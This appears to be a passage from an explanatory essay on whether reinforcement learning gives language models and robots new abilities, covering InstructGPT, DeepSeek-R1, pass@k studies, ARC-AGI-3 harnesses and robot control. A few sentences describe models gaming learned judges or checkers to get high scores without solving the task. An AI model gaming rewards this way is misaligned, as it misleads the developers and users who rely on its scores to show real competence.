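The goal of the reinforcement learning stage was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Making one usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. It requires a long sequence of items, including planks, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, and the network earned a reward for each one. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of continuous play.

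| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | None | Made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for contractors |
| Random network | Yes | Earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Pretrained network | Yes | Learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron |
| Pretrained network, then imitation of videos about the early game | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of episodes |

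The random network failed because it never found a reward to learn from. Even a player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row to get one log. If a random player has an even chance of pressing the button at each step, it will succeed about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. The pretrained network had learned to chop trees from the videos, so reinforcement learning could start from a behaviour that already worked.

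The pretrained network then got stuck at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues thought it did this too rarely, even when it had the materials, for reinforcement learning to work. They trained another copy on videos of the first few minutes of play before starting reinforcement learning. This extra imitation produced no new behaviours, but the network made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks. After reinforcement learning, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent. People given the same goal of making a diamond pickaxe made an iron one in 57 per cent of episodes and collected diamonds in 15 per cent, but they reached the goal more often than the network, in 12 per cent.

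The team also had to stop the network from forgetting. It might have learned from videos how to use a furnace, but it would get no reward for that skill until it had mastered all the earlier steps. They therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained network's behaviour. Without the penalty, the network stopped progressing after 100,000 episodes, having got no further than the simplest wooden items.

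This is strong evidence that the two methods can achieve together what neither achieves alone. It is less clear how much of the improvement was new skill. The pretrained network imitated players who might be building a house or exploring a cave, and nobody could tell it what to make, so part of what reinforcement learning added was a goal. The team had also divided the task into rewarded stages, and a person would have to do the same for most other projects.

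### Rewarding the answers people prefer

GPT-3 could take a request in words, but it often continued the text of the request instead of carrying it out. Asked to explain the Moon landing, it might produce a list of similar requests, because the text it was trained on included pages of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used reinforcement learning to correct this in a model called InstructGPT.

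The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. Contractors then ranked several of its answers to each prompt, and a second model learned to predict their choices. This reward model gives an answer a score *r*, and the chance that a contractor prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance is one half when the scores are equal and 88 per cent with a lead of 2 points. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring answers. A penalty kept the model close to its starting behaviour, as in Minecraft.

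Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining. OpenAI suggested at the time that this training had unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with a prompt.

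Training with a learned judge involves little interaction. The model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets a score, and then the episode ends. If it recommends the wrong repair for a printer, it gets no feedback that the printer is still broken. The judge has no information about the printer either. It was trained only on which answers people liked, and people may like an answer that is confident but wrong. InstructGPT shows that a small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly change how useful a model is. It provides little evidence about independent competence, because nothing in the training required the model to recover from an earlier action.

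### Rewarding the answers that are right

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the learned judge with fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. For mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming questions, it ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a small reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of markers. DeepSeek avoided a learned judge because it expected the model to find ways of getting high scores from the judge without solving the problem.

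The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say 16.
2. The program gives each answer its reward.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group.
4. The training procedure makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

Leaving aside the reward for format, let *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third step gives answer *i* an advantage of

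$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ<sub>r</sub> its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each of these gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. A single right answer among 16 would get 3.87, so the procedure reinforces a rare success strongly. The method is known as GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation.

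Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Accuracy reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly went back to check a step or try another method, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its answers also became difficult to read and sometimes mixed languages, since neither fault affected the reward.

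These results answer one of the technical objections to prediction. In the earlier chess example, pretraining penalised a model for playing a winning move more often than people do. DeepSeek's rule rewards correct answers, however rare they are in the model's data. But the interaction is still limited, because the model works alone until it submits an answer and then receives only a pass or fail.

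An increase from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent could mean that the model had learned new mathematics, or that it had learned to consistently use mathematics it already knew.

### What many attempts can reveal

To tell these explanations apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

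$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A test score is the average over the test's problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 10 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 4 | 34 per cent | 50 per cent |
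| 7 | 52 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 64 | 99.9 per cent | 50 per cent |

The trained model does more than four times as well on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. Training has made the model find one solution reliably but lose another. If training had taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not, the trained model would keep its lead even with a very large number of attempts.

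*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern in this example across mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers (often abbreviated to RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

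A model could get a mathematics answer right by luck if it had enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 questions at least once but in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one of its answers had sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Some of the base model's long answers also went back over earlier steps, which weakens the case that reinforcement learning created this behaviour.

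Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained models' answers. They found that it already tended to write such answers, and concluded that current reinforcement learning methods bring out existing abilities without adding new ones. Six versions of the training algorithm gave similar results. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

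The largest model in the team's main mathematics experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the team used training runs that other researchers had published. A longer run on a larger model might behave differently. The team presented its finding as a limit of current practice, not of reinforcement learning itself, and called for more training, better exploration and interaction over several turns.

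### Getting similar results without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more frequent, another way of choosing among a base model's answers might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using only the probabilities that a base model assigns to its own text.

Suppose a model begins 40 per cent of its solutions with a substitution and always finishes those the same way. It begins the other 60 per cent by expanding an expression, then continues in one of two equally likely ways. Choosing the more likely first step leads to expansion, but the most likely complete solution uses the substitution, at 40 per cent against 30 per cent for each of the other two.

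Karan and Du raised the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, which favours the most likely ones. In this example, the model would then begin with the substitution 61 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent if the probability of each step were raised separately. No program can list every possible long answer, so theirs writes a draft and rewrites it from a random point onwards. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two, without checking whether the answer is right.

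For comparison, they used models that researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Base model | Sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics | 40.0 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
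| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, programming | 21.3 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, sampling recovered most of the improvement in mathematics that came from reinforcement learning, which supports the view that the pretrained model already had the ability. The programming results overstate how well sampling works, because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made Phi worse at programming. A fair comparison on programming would use a model rewarded for writing good programs.

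The method also has drawbacks for models that need to work independently. It generated almost nine times as many tokens per mathematics answer. More importantly, it only works when drafts can be discarded. A system can rewrite a proof repeatedly, but it can't start over after it has sent an email or deleted a file. Tasks that involve such actions require a model to make good choices the first time or know how to repair bad ones, and sampling complete answers doesn't let it practise either skill.

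### Evidence that training can go further

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that most studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. To keep it learning for that long, they penalised it for moving away from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced the copy with the latest version.

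The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model did no better than the original when each had many attempts. This suggests that the disagreement with Yue and colleagues came partly from the choice of tasks. But DeepSeek had already trained the original model to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a pure base model.

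The original model's failure to solve some puzzles does not quite prove that training created the ability to solve them. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. However many attempts researchers run, they can show only that success was very rare, not that it was impossible.

Several studies from 2026 help explain why experiments had different results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve others. As training continued, the losses offset more of the gains. An unchanged pass@256 score may therefore hide roughly equal amounts of learning and forgetting.

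*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) reproduced this in a small experiment that controlled both stages of training. The researchers pretrained a network to recognise images, with some classes much rarer than others, then rewarded it for correct labels. When they used mostly common classes for the reward stage, the network improved on what it already did well, but its pass@k fell. When they used mostly rare classes, pass@k rose at first and later fell because the network was forgetting the common ones. A network that started from random values did not show this decline in pass@k.

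They found a related imbalance in language models. When trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the models improved mostly on the easy ones, although training on the hard ones did the most to expand the range of problems the models could solve. On this account, a model has little to forget when a puzzle is new to it, so its gains are visible. In mathematics and programming, where it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

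Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely changed the models' internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported a similar result for arithmetic, where training changed the model's answers but not how it represented its errors internally. Both results favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly uses what the model learned in pretraining, at least at the scale these researchers could run.

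### Why a little teaching helps

Hard problems are difficult to learn from because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their average reward is 0 and each reward equals that average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the problem from that round. The model would have to solve problems like these to extend its range.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a small amount of teaching. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. The model learned to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems. The team then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a wider set of problems and repeated the whole process twice,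 each time starting from the model's new limit.

The experiments tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, whereas the combined method raised it by 9.8. The new ways of solving problems came from a teacher, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning would have produced them alone. It does show that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve when each stage supplies what the other lacks.

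The Minecraft network had needed the same kind of help. It was stuck because it almost never smelted iron, and more training by imitation allowed it to learn the later steps through reinforcement learning. In both cases, a modest amount of imitation made a rare success common enough to learn from. This is because, as in the earlier calculation about exploration, a small increase in accuracy at each step can make a complete success many times more likely.

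The same calculation also weakens the distinction between creating an ability and making it reliable. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will complete the task 37 per cent of the time. This improvement would look like a mere gain in reliability in tests of single steps, but like a new ability in tests of the whole task.

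For this reason, findings from short mathematics problems may not carry over to long projects. Pass@k also depends on having some way to pick out the right attempt, such as a program that checks a mathematics answer against a known one. A system working unaided on an unsolved problem has no known answer to check against, so it depends much more on its first attempt and on its ability to judge its own work. Even if reinforcement learning adds only reliability, that is a large part of what a system needs to work independently.

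*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the general dispute unresolved but describes a partial consensus that reinforcement learning helps a base model choose better among its existing answers where it already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This fits the evidence from ProRL and from Yue and colleagues. Nearly all of that evidence comes from small models and single answers, however, because the companies that run the largest training programmes have not published comparable tests.

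### What the builders think

Jerry Tworek led the work at OpenAI that produced o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2026, after leaving the company, he told the podcast Core Memory that scaling up this training had proved less powerful than he had expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he had once thought this scaling would lead directly to AGI. He now thinks AGI will require other advances, including learning that continues after deployment, but still expects it by 2029.

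His change of mind counts against a simple version of the combination position, that laboratories need only apply more reinforcement learning to a good foundation model. His view is useful evidence because he saw results that outsiders have not. But the method he described had fallen short of AGI, a very high standard, and he changed his forecast only slightly.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the reinforcement learning from human feedback behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In September 2026, Patel asked him to imagine that superintelligent machines had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Schulman said that models still have poorer judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough. He described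 a cycle in which a new model impresses its users, seems less clever after a month, and is replaced by one that fixes some of its weaknesses. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

He was describing how progress might disappoint, not necessarily predicting that it would. But he also said that these weaknesses already limit research, since a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. In the same conversation, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks in practice. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that models would keep excelling in their training environments and disappointing outside them.

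The weaknesses Schulman described are close to what models still lack to work competently on their own. Training that checks only the final answer rewards self-checking when it improves that answer, but does less to develop a model's judgement on work whose quality no program can measure.

### How much came from better prediction

Pretraining has also improved since GPT-3, so reinforcement learning does not account for all of the improvement in later models. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements that help to separate the two effects. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of several OpenAI base models, which is the same average penalty per token as the loss in Kaplan's scaling law. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI measured it on text from its internal codebase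 that the models had not trained on.

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures convert into the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47 per cent |

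The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about what Kaplan's formula would predict for a model with ten times as many parameters, although that formula came from web text and much smaller models. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began to appear once it moved to the model at 0.76. He regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and reinforcement learning, like prompting, as a way to bring out abilities the model already has. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but Pachocki has access to far larger models than they did.

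AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. During that period, scores on the WebArena benchmark rose from 14 per cent with GPT-4 to 58 per cent with the Computer-Using Agent. If base models were barely getting better at prediction, something else must account for most of that rise, and reinforcement learning is a leading candidate alongside better harnesses.

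Prediction began improving quickly again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results followed but doubts that lower perplexity alone explains them, because much else was improving at the same time. OpenAI has not published a version of the 0.76 model without reinforcement learning for comparison. Pachocki himself notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so perplexity does not capture one of the main effects of the later training.

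The flat stretch in the graph may also be partly an illusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary, which tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, a better model could have received the same score as its predecessor. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. If so, pretraining contributed more between 2023 and 2025 than the figures imply, and reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of the improvement.

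## What kind of interaction is needed

More interaction with an environment might give models the judgement and self-checking that Schulman thought they lacked, but people mean different things by "interaction". A developer may mean practice in software, where a program can check the result. A roboticist may mean contact with the physical world. Tworek and Sutton mean learning that continues after a model's release. A system could have any of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

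### Practice in software

A training environment for a coding agent consists of a task, a set of tools, a checker and a reward. A developer can build one from a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project:

1. The developer restores the code to its state before the fix and gives the model the original bug report.
2. The model writes a command, for example to search the files, edit a line or run the program. Software carries out the command and adds the output to the model's context.
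3. The model reads the output and writes another command. This continues until it submits its work or runs out of steps.
4. The checker runs the tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix, which the model has not seen, and older tests that the code should still pass.
5. The model earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The model makes many attempts at each bug, and a method such as GRPO makes the commands in successful attempts more likely. Environments for computer use work the same way. The model receives a screenshot and chooses clicks and key presses. The checker might then query a shop's database to verify that the order has the right size and address.

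Unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a coding agent gets an error message after a bad edit and can still earn the full reward if it fixes the problem, so its training favours noticing and correcting mistakes.

*DeepSWE* (2025), a project by the research group Agentica and the company Together AI, tested how much such practice adds by training Qwen3-32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 20 percentage points, to 42 per cent. Both scores came from the same starting model, so this is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the rise in scores between successive commercial models. But the model practised on the same type of problem as in the test, so the result does not show how far the skill carries over to other work.

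Checkable tasks suit this training because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, reset them in seconds and score them without paying anyone to read the results. Nobody could write a test for advice to a company on entering a new market, and the true result might take years to appear.

A checker can also define success differently from the person who set the task. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple describe this problem in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which tested AI control of simulated robots. One set of instructions did not specify how far a drawer had to open or which side of a stove was the front. In most failed attempts, the AI stopped because it judged the task complete, and human reviewers generally found its reading of the instructions reasonable. A rival system scored higher, partly because it used a model trained on demonstrations that had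 passed the same checker. Reinforcement learning against a checker like this would teach a model the checker's quirks along with the task.

### Games without instructions

A coding model may do well because it has practised on thousands of similar bugs. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, released a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, explains that the agent receives no instructions or stated objective, so it has to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

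Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), which uses the games to test a different kind of agent, 25 are public, 55 are reserved for the foundation's own evaluations and 55 for a competition. Its formula for the score on one game is equivalent to

$$S=\min\Big(\sum_{l\le k} w_l,\ \sum_{l\le k} w_l e_l\Big),\qquad w_l=\frac{2l}{L(L+1)},\qquad e_l=\min\Big(\Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^{2},\ 1.15\Big)$$

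Here *L* is the number of levels, *k* is how many the agent completes, and *h* and *a* are the numbers of actions the human baseline and the agent took on level *l*. The weight *w* makes later levels count for more, and *e* squares any inefficiency. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each level scores 25 per cent if it finishes every level, and 7 per cent if it finishes only the first three of six.

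The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at least one person with no prior knowledge solved each of the 135 games. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The best model at launch was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37 per cent. After the foundation rescored the models in April, the best result from that release was 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every game with ten times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 1 per cent, so 0.50 per cent doesn't mean that the model solved one game in 200. The baseline has also become easier to match. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, but by September ARC Prize described it as the median of the players who completed a level.

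Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date of result | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50 per cent | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8 per cent | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 per cent | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Reported December 2026 | 49.8 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
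| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reported December 2026 | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported December 2026 | 81.2 per cent | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the foundation's annual results.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction in comparable games. Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics,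 but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is one person's test, but the results fit Ngo's warning that practice on a narrow range of tasks can produce skill that doesn't extend far beyond them.

### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's two September tests used the same weights (parameters) but different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses which written notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and summarises the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

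In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why this matters. The official harness then discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

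Astra's results at different settings support this explanation. In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even the one labelled "none". On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs were more than three times as fast.

A gap this large between runs of one model shows that a low score may reflect lost memory instead of an inability to learn from interaction. Notes can also leave out too much. Astra's notes were unusually precise and included its own shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but it still lost more than a third of the possible score without its earlier reasoning.

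François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts memory settings that are available to every customer and were not built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter doesn't supply such strategies.

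Astra, run in the adapter harness at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. LeCun used the example of a teenager learning to drive to suggest that AI systems need far more trials than people do. Astra may have had a lot of relevant practice before it saw these games, but it needed less experience in the games themselves than a typical successful player. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

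### Robots that practise

In 2022 a language model could suggest sensible household steps but could not tell which of them a particular robot was able to carry out. Ahn and colleagues at Google addressed this with SayCan, which they described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot had a list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. The language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the request, and a value estimate, learned by reinforcement learning, gave the skill's chance of success from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two:

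$$\text{score}(a)=P(a\mid\text{request})\times V(a\mid\text{current view})$$

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.3, but there is no vacuum cleaner in sight. If the robot's chances of success are 0.05 and 0.8, multiplying them by the scores gives 0.025 and 0.24, so the robot chooses the sponge.

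On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan 84 per cent of the time and carried it out successfully 74 per cent of the time. Without the value estimates, it chose a suitable plan only 67 per cent of the time, so learning from experience what the robot could do improved its choices. In a real kitchen, the rate of successful execution fell to 60 per cent. The robot was also limited to its list of skills.

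Later robot models chose the movements as well. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pretrained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to turn a camera view and an instruction into motion. The American company Physical Intelligence released a model of this kind, π<sub>0.5</sub>, in 2025. In November of that year, *A VLA That Learns From Experience* described a successor that also practised:

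1. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it gets into difficulty. This adds examples of recovery, as DAgger does.
2. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task succeeds.
3. Software labels each action as better or worse than expected, according to how the estimate changed.
4. The model learns from both kinds of action along with their labels. In use, it receives the "better" label and produces that kind of action.

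The fourth step lets the model use poor attempts without imitating them, which addresses the problem of copying good and bad moves alike. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90 per cent on most of the tasks, but not on folding the most varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These results are good evidence that practice on a real robot makes a specific job more reliable.

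### General models at the controls

By late 2026, general models were controlling robots on tasks they had not been trained on. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes an earlier view that language models could make high-level plans but were too slow, and understood space and physics too poorly, to take full control of a robot. Isola thought newer models were starting to overcome these limits.

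Bagherieh and colleagues tested this with a harness that gave a general model camera images, the ability to run code and direct control of a robot arm, but no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. They compared it with π<sub>0.5</sub> and FLUX 3 Action, which predicts how a scene will change as well as what to do. Each system attempted each of 12 tasks nine times on real robots.

| System | Successes out of 108 | Average time for a success |
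|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30 | 62 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Apple's harness | 104 | 280 seconds, including 211 of reasoning |

Part of the difference comes from the conditions, because Opus could clear a controller error and continue, whereas an error ended the attempt for the other two. The π<sub>0.5</sub> model had learned from demonstrations, so the trial provides little evidence about Physical Intelligence's later model, which had practised. But neither of the other two managed to cover three cubes with cups and then uncover the yellow one, while Opus did so in all nine attempts.

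The choice of general model mattered most. On 120 simulated tasks, the same harness succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts with Opus 4.5 and 82.8 per cent with Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 made similar progress "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". Anthropic has not disclosed how much robot data its general training includes, so the models may have learned from some.

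These results weaken the claim that a system must train in a body to act competently in the physical world, but the models still depended on interaction while they worked. When a book lay too flat to grasp, the agent pushed it to the edge of the table. It also compared the arm's actual movements with its commands and found that a camera was badly calibrated. Lampinen and colleagues' models had likewise trained without acting but needed to experiment at test time. Perception also mattered, as Opus 5.5's success rate in simulation fell from 82.8 to 36.8 per cent when written descriptions replaced the images.

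Robots under this kind of control are still slow. Opus took ten minutes on average to push four cubes into a row, and a system that pauses to reason between movements can't catch a falling cup. Most of Opus's difficulties on the real robots involved collisions with the table, a bin or the robot itself. Bagherieh and colleagues do not consider the method practical yet, and Isola says it may be less reliable than established systems where safety matters. In a June 2026 experiment reported by Benzinga, Opus 4.7 could position a robot behind a beach ball but could not move the ball precisely. Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen would combine precise handling, heat and timing, and is much harder than Apple's tabletop tasks.

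### Learning after deployment

David Silver and Richard Sutton made the broadest argument for learning from interaction in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They thought AI was running short of human data that could still improve it, and that imitating people could not take a system far beyond what people already know. They expected agents to learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, act on the world directly, learn from rewards based on measured results, and develop their own ways of reasoning. A health agent, for example, might track a person's sleep and heart rate for months and change its advice according to what worked.

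Their main example of success was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This supports the case for learning through practice where software can check the results. It is weaker evidence for the health agent, which would have to learn from slow, noisy results in one person's life.

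Most released models do not learn this way, because their weights stay fixed until the company trains a new version. Tworek considers this a barrier to AGI. "There isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs", he says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

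One reply is that a model can change its behaviour without changing its weights. It can keep a failed attempt in its context, or write down what went wrong and read the note next time. Bagherieh and colleagues tested written notes on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. After each attempt, the agent recorded useful observations, strategies and code. Its success rate was 26.4 per cent with no experience and, after practising each task, 84.1 per cent on layouts it had not seen, which was higher than any entry on the benchmark's leaderboard. In a separate test, it attempted each task once, in sequence, and its success rate reached 57.6 per cent. The notes also helped with tasks it had not yet tried, and learning new tasks did not erase earlier gains.

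Tworek is right that such a model does not update its internal knowledge, but the experiment shows that it can still learn a good deal from failure. The gain from one pass is close to the gain from a new generation of model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent on the same benchmark and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, both without practising the tasks first. The comparison is rough, because the harnesses may have differed and Anthropic did not train the newer model on the agent's notes.

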